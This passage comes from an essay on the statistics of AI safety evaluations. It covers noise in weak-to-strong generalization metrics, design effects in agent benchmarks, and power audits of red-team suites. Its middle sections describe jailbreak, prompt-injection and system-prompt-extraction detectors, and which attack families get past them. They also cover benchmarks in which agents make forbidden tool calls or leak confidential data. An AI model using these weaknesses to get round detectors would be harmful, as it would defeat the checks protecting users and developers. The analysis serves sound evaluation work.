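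On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even when a very small teacher supervised a much larger student. It rose with the size of both models and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest teachers and fell as the student grew. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Because student size had opposite effects on language tasks and chess, a trend across sizes on one type of task may not hold on another.

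The language results are medians over the datasets, which hide some of the variation. Confidence training greatly raised the median PGR for the largest students and helped on most datasets, but on some it made little difference or lowered accuracy.

Later studies repeated these experiments with open models. Students usually still outperformed their teachers, but the gains from new methods varied between pairs. *EnsemW2S* (2024), which combines several weak teachers, found a PGR above 100% when GPT-2-medium taught GPT-2-large. When models learned from easy questions and then answered hard ones, its method improved the teachers but not the students in the smallest and largest pairs. It concludes that capability distinguishes weak models from strong ones better than size does.

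In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), 7-billion-parameter students improved more with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The gain was also larger when a 3-billion model taught a 7-billion one than when a 1.5-billion model taught a 3-billion one. The paper attributes this second difference to the larger student, but the teacher was larger too, so the effects of student and teacher size can't be separated.

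*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used four pairs of open models, but Llama2-7B was the teacher in three of them, so the pairs are not independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* examined whether students gain more from teachers whose mistakes differ from their own. Teacher-student similarity varied little across its pairs within any one task, so a single task provides little evidence on that question.

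In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a two-stage training method. It first trains the student on answers the teacher gives consistently, then uses that student to label the questions the teacher found hard. The table shows the gain over plain training on the teacher's answers for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and science questions (SciQ).

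| Pair and task | Ceiling minus teacher, points | Gain in accuracy, points | Gain in PGR, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B, GSM8K | 5.6 | 6.3 | 113 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B, MATH | 9.4 | 8.0 | 85 |
| DeepSeek, 7B to 67B, GSM8K | 27.3 | 10.6 | 39 |
| DeepSeek, 7B to 67B, MATH | 8.2 | 5.0 | 61 |
| Qwen, 1.8B to 7B, SciQ | 6.2 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Qwen, 1.8B to 14B, SciQ | 9.7 | 1.1 | 11 |

The method helped in all six cases, but these cover only four pairs and three teachers. The first four results are also the best of many filter settings, all scored on the same test questions. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the 16 settings of the second stage gave PGRs from 82% to 121%. The Qwen results, which used one fixed filter threshold, are the smallest, but they also come from a different task.

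The two measures of gain also give different results for where the method worked best. DeepSeek on GSM8K had the largest gain in accuracy but only the fourth-largest gain in PGR, because the gap between its teacher and ceiling was so wide.

### Why PGR is noisy when the gap is small

If the teacher scores 0.60, a one-percentage-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.10 when the ceiling is 0.70 and by 0.20 when it is 0.65. In Shi and colleagues' results, plain training of Llama 3 on GSM8K gave a PGR of 7%, or about five more correct answers than the teacher out of 1,319 questions.

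Errors in the teacher's and ceiling model's scores matter as well. The delta method approximates the uncertainty of a ratio by treating it as a straight line close to the estimate. If the three errors are independent, it gives

standard error of PGR ≈ √(student variance + PGR² × ceiling variance + (1 − PGR)² × teacher variance) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each variance is the squared standard error of that model's score. Suppose each score has a standard error of one point, which takes about 2,300 prompts at an accuracy of 65%, and the estimated PGR is 0.6. The numerator is then 1.23 points. Dividing by a gap of 10 points gives a standard error of 0.12, and a gap of 5 points gives 0.25.

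The straight-line approximation fails when the gap itself is uncertain, because the denominator could be close to zero. Fieller's method avoids the approximation. For any candidate value θ of the true PGR, it calculates

student − θ × ceiling − (1 − θ) × teacher

If θ is correct, this quantity averages zero. The 95% interval contains every θ for which the observed quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

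| Ceiling minus teacher | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| 10 points | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.86 |
| 5 points | 0.12 to 1.08 | 0.06 to 1.23 |
| 2.5 points | −0.37 to 1.57 | every value |

In the last row, the data are consistent with every value of PGR, because the gap is not significantly different from zero. With these standard errors, that happens whenever the gap is below about 2.8 points. The measured ceiling can also fall below the teacher's score, which makes PGR invalid, as *Reliability-Aware Alignment* notes. Dropping such pairs after seeing the scores also selects pairs by their results.

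Testing all three models on the same prompts makes PGR more precise. The weights in Fieller's formula (1, −θ and −(1 − θ)) add up to zero, so an error that raises or lowers all three scores equally cancels. If the three scores have equal standard errors and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of PGR is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. A bootstrap over prompts has to resample the same prompts for all three models to keep this benefit.

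Shi and colleagues checked whether 500 MATH questions were enough by retesting the DeepSeek models on 5,000. They found similar accuracies and concluded that the smaller set was reliable. But PGR fell for 12 of the 13 versions of their method, and the number at or above 100% fell from eight to three. The PGR of the best first-stage version fell from 119.5% to 98.5%. Most of the PGRs moved together because all 13 versions share one teacher and one ceiling model, and the gap between those two models was 8.2 points on the small test and 10.8 on the large one. By the delta method, the standard error of the 119.5% figure is about 34 percentage points if the errors are independent and about 24 if their correlation is 0.5, so a change of 21 points is unsurprising.

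When a team compares two methods on the same pair, the teacher's score cancels in the numerator:

difference in PGR = (new student − baseline student) / (ceiling − teacher)

The two students' accuracies alone determine whether the new method is better on that pair. Dividing by the gap adds noise and, when the team averages over pairs, gives more weight to pairs with smaller gaps. A gain of one accuracy point counts four times as much on a pair with a gap of 5 points as on a pair with a gap of 20.

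Raw accuracy avoids these problems, but unlike PGR, it doesn't account for how much improvement was possible. A gain of 3 points means more when only 5 points were available than when 20 were. A team can report the accuracies of the teacher, the ceiling model and both students for every pair, test the difference in accuracy, and give PGR as a secondary description. It can also set a minimum gap before choosing its pairs, which would prevent the worst cases in the table.

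### Sizes of one model family

Using several sizes of an open model family, such as Llama or Qwen, is an easy way to get more model pairs. However, models in the same family usually share much of their pretraining data, design and training methods. If any of these makes a safety method work unusually well, it will probably do so on every size.

Chang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much information this dependence removes. In their study, pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse. If four sizes of a family had an intraclass correlation of 0.49, they would provide about as much information about the average as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.49) = 1.6 independent models. The interval for that share runs from 12% to 70%, which would give 2.9 to 1.3 independent models. Real families may share more than data, which would lower the number, while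 differences between sizes could raise it. The study's 25 mixtures are also less varied than models from different companies.

A trend across model sizes measures something different from an average over independent units. If a gain rises steadily with size, that is evidence that the method will keep working on a somewhat larger model of the same family, which is often what a safety team wants to know. The trend can also explain differences between units that would otherwise count as noise. Testing the prediction on a size held out of development, as Burns and colleagues did with GPT-4, strengthens the evidence. But fitting a line uses two degrees of freedom, so with four sizes only two remain and the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30. A trend within one family also can't show how the method works on another family.

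Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012) between model size and emergent misalignment across 13 models. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.19 to 0.89. But they come from four open families plus GPT-4o, and at least three pairs are base and instruction-trained versions of the same model. Counting each family once would leave five points, and a correlation of 0.67 among five points has a p-value of about 0.22. Most of the correlation came from the models with more than 200 billion parameters, a pattern that fits a threshold as well as a steady rise.

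The correlation was 0.90 for 12 models trained on reckless medical advice instead of code. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to code, but it tells us little about other model families.

### Measured variation compared with the theory

| Study | What changed | Repeats | Measured variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning seed | 5 seeds on each of 4 model–dataset combinations | Up to 9 points between the lowest and highest harmfulness |
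| *DACE* | Safety-training seed | 3 seeds per method on 1 model | Standard deviations of about 0.2 to 1.6 points |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Fine-tuning seed and model | 2 seeds on each of 5 models with an effect | Standard deviation of 0.66 between seeds and 1.1 between models, on a 10-point scale |
| Chang and colleagues | Safety-training order and pretrained model | 150 models | 19% of variance from the order, 81% from the pretrained model |
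| *From Detection to Refusal* | Sampling of answers only | 5 seeds on each of 6 models | Standard deviations of up to 4.8 points |
| Burns and colleagues | Type of task and size of models | 22 language datasets, chess and reward modelling | PGR from near zero to above 50% |
| Shi and colleagues | Model pair and task | 6 combinations | Standard deviation of the gain: 3.9 accuracy points, or 41 PGR points |

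On a scale from 0 to 1, the seed standard deviations in *DACE* are at most 0.016, and the largest in Fraser and colleagues' study is about 0.04. The worked example's 0.10 is therefore too high for these attack and refusal rates. A value of 0.10 is more realistic for PGR, because a seed standard deviation of 0.016 in the student's accuracy becomes 0.20 in PGR when the gap between teacher and ceiling is 8 points.

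The choice between more seeds and more units depends on the ratio of seed variance to unit variance, which was 0.44 in the worked example and is 0.37 for Schreiber and Goldstein's five models. Their effect is a difference between two versions of the same model, so it is close to a unit-level gain. At a ratio of 0.37, the budget formula makes a second seed per model worthwhile once preparing a new model costs about eleven times as much as another seed. This ratio is uncertain because it comes from only five models, all selected for showing an effect, but a team with no measurements of its own could use it as a starting point.

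## Transfer experiments: variation across attack families and tasks

Transfer experiments keep the model and the method but change the attack family or the task, whereas repeating a training run with a new seed or on a new model leaves the test unchanged. Transfer experiments usually take fewer resources than adding model pairs, because a new attack family requires new prompts and, at most, retraining a small classifier.

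### Leaving out one family at a time

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while working. Many defences against both rely on a detector, a classifier that flags suspicious prompts. In a leave-one-family-out test, researchers train a detector on all attack families except one, score it on the missing family, and repeat for every family. The resulting detectors share most of their training data, so their scores aren't fully independent and any interval computed from them is approximate.

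Researchers often evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested transfer across 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, using classifiers that read the internal activations of four language models. Ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset into both the training and the test data, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leaving out one dataset at a time. For individual datasets, the loss in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points. Accuracy on 500 prompts has a 95% interval of at most ±4.4 points, so prompt noise can't explain a 25-point loss on a dataset of that size. A team that left out only one dataset could have concluded that the classifier transfers almost perfectly or that it fails badly,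 depending on the dataset.

Part of the loss comes from classifiers learning to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Another classifier in the same study identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. A held-out dataset therefore tests transfer to a new source and writing style as well as to new attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) similarly can't separate the effect of the attack type from the quirks of the dataset, because it uses each dataset to represent one kind of change, such as moving from direct to indirect injections.

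Some detectors show almost no variation between families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The detector caught 100%, 99.90%, 100% and 100% of attacks from four left-out families. Each family had about 1,000 attacks, so 99.90% means one missed attack, and the differences are no larger than prompt noise. The detector may work on every family, or these four may share a detectable feature that others lack. If each family counts only as stopped or not stopped, the zero-failure bound for four stopped families still allows up to 53% of all families to get through.

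Other detectors vary widely across attack methods. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares detectors on five methods of attacking models that process images and text. The table shows three of its baselines. The intervals use the t distribution with the five attack methods as units.

| Detector | AUROC on each of five attack methods | Average | Standard deviation | 95% interval for attack methods in general |
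|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.51, 0.50, 0.44, 0.92, 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.28 to 0.82 |
| CIDER | 0.20, 0.67, 0.53, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.64 |
| JailGuard | 0.35, 0.54, 0.55, 0.49, 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.38 to 0.58 |

Without its one good result, MirrorCheck's average falls from 0.55 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.22 are larger than the between-unit standard deviation of 0.15 assumed in the worked example. However, they measure the variation in each detector's performance. The gain of one detector over another would vary less if some attacks are hard for both.

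Many papers report an average over attack families with an error bar that doesn't include the variation between families. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests detectors of attacks on AI agents, which are models that act through tools. It holds out each of seven attack families in turn, based on categories from the security organisation OWASP, along with harmless sessions from the same computers so that a detector can't succeed by recognising the machine. The reported error bar is the average within-fold standard error. If that were 0.02 and the seven scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error for attack families in general would be 0.10 / √7 = 0.038, almost twice as large.

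Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks from one family. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four language models and twelve attack families, at thresholds that limit how often the detector flags harmless prompts. Changing a detector's reference examples sometimes raised detection of one family and lowered it for others. Tuning a detector on one family can therefore make it worse on families that the team doesn't check.

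A detector's false positive rate also varies with the source of the harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 curated instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. With 200 prompts, the true rate on curated instructions would usually be within about 3 points of 5%, so most of the increase came from the change of source.

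### Narrow intervals over a wide spread

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports enough detail to compare the two kinds of interval on the same data. The study tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refrain from carrying them out. Six models worked as assistants in six fields, such as finance and education, with tools that could retrieve sensitive data. Each field had seven scenarios designed to get the model to make a forbidden tool call. The safe rate is the share of conversations with no forbidden call.

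The first column of rates below gives the published 95% intervals, which treat each model's roughly 756 conversations as independent. The last column gives t intervals computed from the six field averages.

| Model | Safe rate, with published interval | Lowest and highest field | Interval with fields as units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% (77 to 83) | 49% and 98% | 60 to 99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% (27 to 34) | 12% and 48% | 15 to 46 |
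| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% (30 to 37) | 17% and 50% | 17 to 49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% (18 to 24) | 5% and 43% | 5 to 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% (27 to 34) | 7% and 57% | 8 to 52 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% (20 to 26) | 2% and 51% | 3 to 44 |

The intervals across fields are roughly 4.5 to 7 times as wide. Each field's average is based on only 14 prompts, each repeated nine times, so some of the spread between fields may reflect the choice of scenarios.

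Six fields are enough to establish a large difference. Claude's safe rate was higher than GPT-5.2's in every field, by 11 to 74 points, with an average lead of 49 points (paired interval 27 to 71). The lead varied a lot because the two models did badly in different fields. Cartagena and Teixeira state that no model reverses the order of difficulty, but their own results contradict this, since infrastructure was Claude's worst field and GPT-5.2's third best. Comparing two models on the same fields doesn't cancel differences of this kind.

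### The design effect

The twelve invented training runs gave only about as much information as four and a half runs on separate pairs. The reduction comes from the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of results in a group and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The number of results divided by the design effect is called the effective sample size.

In *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), each agent attempted each of 44 tasks five times in simulated email, calendar, document, file-storage and chat services. On 24 of the tasks, the agent could do something unsafe, such as forwarding confidential data. In a pilot, the intraclass correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.48. The design effect for these 24 tasks is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.92, so each agent's 120 attempts at them give about as much information as 120 / 2.92 = 41 independent attempts.

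| Safety tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 41 |
| 24 | 30 | 720 | 48 |
| 24 | unlimited | unlimited | 50 |
| 48 | 5 | 240 | 82 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 |

Li and colleagues chose five attempts per task partly because their pilot gave consistent results. When they split ten attempts at each task into two halves, largely the same tasks were hard in both. This is evidence that five attempts measure these 44 tasks fairly well, but the evaluation still samples only 44 tasks from the work an agent might do.

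The correlation also depends on the model. With the full set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both acted unsafely in 23% of attempts. Li and colleagues' 95% intervals, computed by resampling whole tasks, run from 8% to 40% for Opus and from 11% to 35% for Flash-Lite. If all 120 attempts were independent, both intervals would run from about 15% to 31%. The published widths imply a correlation of roughly 0.9 for Opus and 0.4 for Flash-Lite. Opus tended to do the same thing each time it attempted a task. Across all 44 tasks, it succeeded in at least 60% of attempts on 22 and never on 16, leaving six in between. The pilot's correlation of 0.48 came from Flash-Lite, so it is probably too low for stronger models.

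Several agents without instructions never acted unsafely, so resampling gave them an interval of 0% to 0%, although the upper bound on the rate of unsafe behavior after zero failures in 24 tasks is 12%.

Li and colleagues found that agents succeeded 23 points less often on the 14 tasks that involve several services than on the 30 that involve one. They tested this difference across 33 combinations of model and settings and got a p-value below 0.001. But all 33 combinations used the same 44 tasks, so the test supports only the claim that these 14 tasks are harder than these 30 for many agents. A general claim about tasks with several services needs a test with tasks as the units. Li and colleagues also say that the tasks may differ in complexity for other reasons.

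### Two benchmarks with eleven groups

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models on long jobs in which each step may depend on earlier ones. Each job takes place in a generated "world", a simulated set of web services with its own storyline. The longest jobs, with 20 steps, cover eleven worlds, and each model attempted each job five times, for 55 runs per model.

According to Wan and colleagues, treating these runs as independent would make the interval about half as wide as it should be. Doubling the width implies a design effect of about 4, and therefore a correlation of about 0.75 and an effective sample size of about 14. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 72.7% of its runs, with a 90% interval from 45.5% to 90.9%. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval from about 63% to 83%.

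Most of the failures occurred in a few worlds. In two of the eleven, no model completed the 20-step job. Leaving them out raises GPT-5.5's score from 72.7% to 88.9%. In the other nine worlds, the most common failure was doing all the work correctly and then giving a wrong or incomplete final answer. This happened 169 times, 167 of them in just two worlds. Wan and colleagues conclude that this failure is specific to particular kinds of job, not a general weakness. A team testing only one or two worlds couldn't have discovered this.

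The intervals of all 19 models overlap, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the results don't separate them. Every model faced the same worlds, though, so a paired comparison might have separated some. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), Turkel, Sun and colleagues had 13 models build and change video games in Roblox Studio. The models' intervals also all overlapped, but a paired test distinguished 34 of the 78 pairs, and 15 after correction for multiple comparisons. With 84 tasks, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power for the median pair of models was 18.3 points without pairing and 9.2 points with it.

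OpenGameEval's 84 tasks also fall into eleven groups, one for each scene file, and tasks in the same file share objects and scripts. Averaged over the models, the correlation between the pass rates of tasks in the same file was zero to three decimal places, although Turkel and colleagues had expected these tasks to be related. The design effect was 1.00, and resampling whole files instead of tasks increased the standard errors by only 6%.

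The zero correlation is between different tasks in the same scene, while the other two are between repeated attempts at the same task. Repeated attempts are also correlated in OpenGameEval, where each model attempted every task 16 times, for 1,344 attempts per model. If those attempts were independent, the best model's pass rate would have a standard error of 1.4 points. The published standard error, based on resampling tasks, is 4.9 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.8.

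| Benchmark | Results in a group | Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawsBench, safety tasks | 5 attempts at one task | 0.48 | 2.9 | 41 of 120 |
| APIFlow-Bench, 20-step jobs | 5 attempts in one world | about 0.75 | about 4 | about 14 of 55 |
| OpenGameEval | 16 attempts at one task | about 0.8 | about 13 | about 104 of 1,344 |
| OpenGameEval | about 8 tasks in one scene | 0.00 | 1.0 | 84 of 84 |

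Tasks that share material therefore don't always give similar results. In OpenGameEval, task difficulty apparently depended on the request, not the scene. The estimate of zero correlation is uncertain because it comes from only eleven files. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.12, which would give a design effect of about 1.8.

The kind of task did matter in OpenGameEval. The five best models were within 1.1 points of each other on the whole set, but 5.0 points apart on tasks that require writing scripts and 12.5 points apart on tasks that require changing the scene. Among five identical models, chance alone would typically produce gaps of 2.3 points on scripts and 4.0 on scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 13 models on scripts and eighth on scenes.

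### Repeated runs in *Mind the GAP*

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested whether the wording of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, changes how often a model makes forbidden calls. They compared three wordings for each of six models, and 16 of the 18 comparisons were significant after correction. Their test treated the roughly 252 conversations per model and wording as independent, although these were three runs of each of 84 configurations. They acknowledge that this makes the standard errors too small.

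As a check, they repeated the tests 100 times, each time with one randomly chosen run per configuration. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons stayed significant, including all six between the neutral wording and the one that stressed safety. The other three had the smallest effects. The check removes the correlation between runs of the same configuration, but not between configurations that share a scenario or a field. The 84 configurations are 42 scenarios from six fields, each phrased in two ways, so the result is good evidence about these scenarios and weaker evidence about new fields.

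Keeping one run per configuration also discards two-thirds of the data. The team could instead have averaged each configuration's three runs and made a paired comparison of the wordings across configurations.

Correlated runs also weaken null results. Cartagena and Teixeira found no sign that blocking forbidden calls discouraged models from attempting them, and estimated that they could have detected a difference of 10 to 13 points with 80% power. This estimate also assumes independent runs. If the correlation were 0.48, as in the ClawsBench pilot, three runs per configuration would give a design effect of 1.96, raising the smallest detectable difference to 14–18 points.

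### When two families count as one

Two attack families count as separate units if, once the average gain is known, the method's gain on one gives no information about its gain on the other. Four or five families are too few to estimate how correlated the gains are, so a team has to judge from how the attacks work and where the prompts came from. Whether two families are separate can also depend on the defence. A filter that flags unusual strings of characters may treat all attacks that add such strings alike, whereas a detector that uses the model's activations may not.

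Three of the twelve families in Tehabsim and colleagues' study, for example, use the same persuasive-paraphrasing method, with a different model writing the prompts in each. Two more use an attacking model to refine a prompt over several attempts, and another two add a string of characters to the request. Tehabsim and colleagues describe the families in these groups, and counting each group once leaves eight units. If the standard deviation between units stays the same, going from twelve units to eight makes the interval for the average about 32% wider. If a defence stopped all the families, the upper bound on the share of families that would succeed would rise from 22% to 31%.

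The prompts within a family can have the same problem. In one of the twelve families, all the published prompts made the same request and differed mainly in the added characters. Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests to test whether the detectors' results held for other requests.

Merging related attack families also changes the average. Suppose a defence reduces the success of six attack families by 20, 22, 21, 4, 12 and −2 points, and the first three are variants of one attack. The mean reduction is 12.8 points across all six families, but 8.8 points if the three variants are averaged and counted as one family.

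| Counting | Gains | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate families | 20, 22, 21, 4, 12, −2 | 12.8 | 2.3 to 23.3 |
| Variants merged | 21, 4, 12, −2 | 8.8 | −7.1 to 24.6 |

The result is significant if the variants count as separate families, which gives one attack half the weight in the average, but not if they count as one family. A team should therefore decide how to group its attack families before it sees the scores. It can also report the result both ways, since readers may disagree with its grouping.

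When models are the units, the sample size also depends on how many of them are independent. APIFlow-Bench included some jobs that all 19 models failed on all five attempts. Wan and colleagues used this result to bound the chance that a new model would pass such a job at least once in five attempts. If the 19 models are independent, the upper bound is 14.6%. But they judged that the models came from only about seven independent training pipelines, which raises the bound to 34.8%. Treating all 95 attempts as independent would have given an upper bound of 3.1% on the chance of passing a single attempt.

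Turkel and colleagues estimated that 79% of the variance in ability among their 13 models lies between developers. By the design effect, the 13 models provide about as much information as between four and five independent ones. To check whether newer models had gained an unfair advantage on tasks that had been public for longer, they averaged the changes within each of the four developers' model families. The four averages were 0.7, 2.9, −1.6 and −5.8 points, and the t interval for their mean was −6.9 to 5.0. They report no consistent evidence of an advantage and note that the interval is wide.

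Merging families that are really independent also reduces the degrees of freedom, which requires a larger multiplier. The increase is small when there are many units. Going from 84 tasks to 11 scene files raises the multiplier only from 1.99 to 2.23, but going from six attack families to three raises it from 2.57 to 4.30. The decision about merging therefore matters most in the studies that have the least data for making it.

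## Audits: what published safety evaluations can detect

Many published safety evaluations report a score and the number of prompts but little about uncertainty. An audit uses the reported numbers to calculate the smallest improvement that a test of that size could have detected.

### Eight safety test suites

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec. Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test suites to detect a drop in harmful answers from 1% of prompts with an older model to 0.5% with a newer one. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons and tested each comparison at the 5% level, looking only for improvement. The table shows four of the suites.

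| Suite | Prompts | What it contains | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful requests | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Multiple-choice questions about safety | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

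A normal approximation gives 24% power for AdvBench, close to Kaur's 22.6%. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 520) = 0.00535, so the true difference of 0.005 is 0.93 standard errors. A one-sided test requires a measured difference of 1.645 standard errors for significance, so the measured difference has to exceed the true one by 0.71 standard errors, which happens 24% of the time. The approximation is rough because the models would give only about five and three harmful answers. The same calculation gives 59% for SafetyBench.

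Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed a 1% harm rate, so these figures don't measure the suites' quality. If the older model gave harmful answers to 8% of prompts, half of the suites would have enough power to detect a halving of that rate. XSTest and SafetyBench, the suites at the two ends of the range, don't measure how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. Kaur included them because developers cite all eight suites in support of the same kind of claim.

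Kaur's simulation also treats the two models as if they had answered unrelated sets of prompts. In practice they usually answer the same ones, which allows a paired test. In the best case, the newer model fails only on prompts that the older one also fails. A one-sided sign test on the prompts where they differ would then have 80% power with about 1,340 prompts, well below 3,679 but still more than twice the size of AdvBench.

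### How much a clean result is worth

A low-powered comparison can still give useful information about one model, especially if the model never gives a harmful answer. Kaur measures this information with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a model's true harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n independent prompts is

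likelihood ratio = (0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ

A model that fails on 1% of prompts is 0.073 times as likely to pass all 520 AdvBench prompts as a model that fails on 0.5%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should put the probability of the higher one at 7% after a clean result. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%, because a model with either rate would often pass all 520 prompts.

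The next table gives the number of prompts required for a clean result to shift the odds by a given factor towards the lower rate, which is always half the higher rate.

| Shift in the odds | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The factor a developer needs depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the developer should require a factor of 100. SafetyBench, the largest suite in the audit, has enough prompts to reach that factor at a rate of 1%, but too few to reach even a factor of 10 at 0.1%.

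Kaur uses this calculation to argue against people who consider safety benchmarks worthless. With 520 prompts and a higher rate above about 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because once the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single harmful answer is also evidence for the lower rate, since the riskier model would usually have given more than one. At a higher rate of 1%, for example, both results favour the safer model, and the clean result just favours it more strongly.

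The formula assumes that the prompts are nearly independent. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal one. At that rate, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 150 independent ones, and a clean result would shift the odds by a factor of about 2 instead of 14.

A clean result can be much weaker evidence when the prompts come from few attack families. Suppose the 520 prompts come from ten families, and each family either always works on a given model or never does. If the two hypotheses are that 1% or 0.5% of all families work, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is (0.99 / 0.995)¹⁰ = 0.95, which is almost no evidence. Real families fall between this extreme and full independence.

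The same question of what to count arises when human experts attack a model, adjusting each prompt in response to the last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, but one campaign can still be very informative. For example, if a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. Achieving the same shift with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A developer can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, but according to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports such a test.

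Kaur also shows how an unclear unit can make a published number hard to use. In 2023, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had given a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

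### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of statistical reporting in language-model benchmarks. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six major conferences for benchmarks of language models, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that met the criteria. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The true share could be somewhat different, because two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The figure mainly describes capability benchmarks, since only 8.1% of the benchmarks (about 36 papers) were about alignment.

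Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose any of their tasks. For the other benchmarks, as for hand-picked model pairs, error bars alone would not support a claim about tasks in general.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty in some way, usually with a disclaimer, and that 79% mainly or only reported the proportion of passes and failures. They say these proportions typically lack confidence intervals, but don't count how many had them. Their figures can't show whether safety researchers report uncertainty more or less often than the researchers in Bean and colleagues' survey. Yu and colleagues regard their exact counts as indicative.

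A much smaller review, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), covers alignment papers instead of benchmarks. Navaie coded ten papers as a pilot for a planned sample of at least 30. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The 95% interval for the share of alignment papers with independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie's conclusion that such verification can't be common is reasonable, although one person coded all ten papers and the interval doesn't account for coding errors.

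Companies' own safety documents report even less. Kaur reviewed nine of them and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how correlated the trials were.

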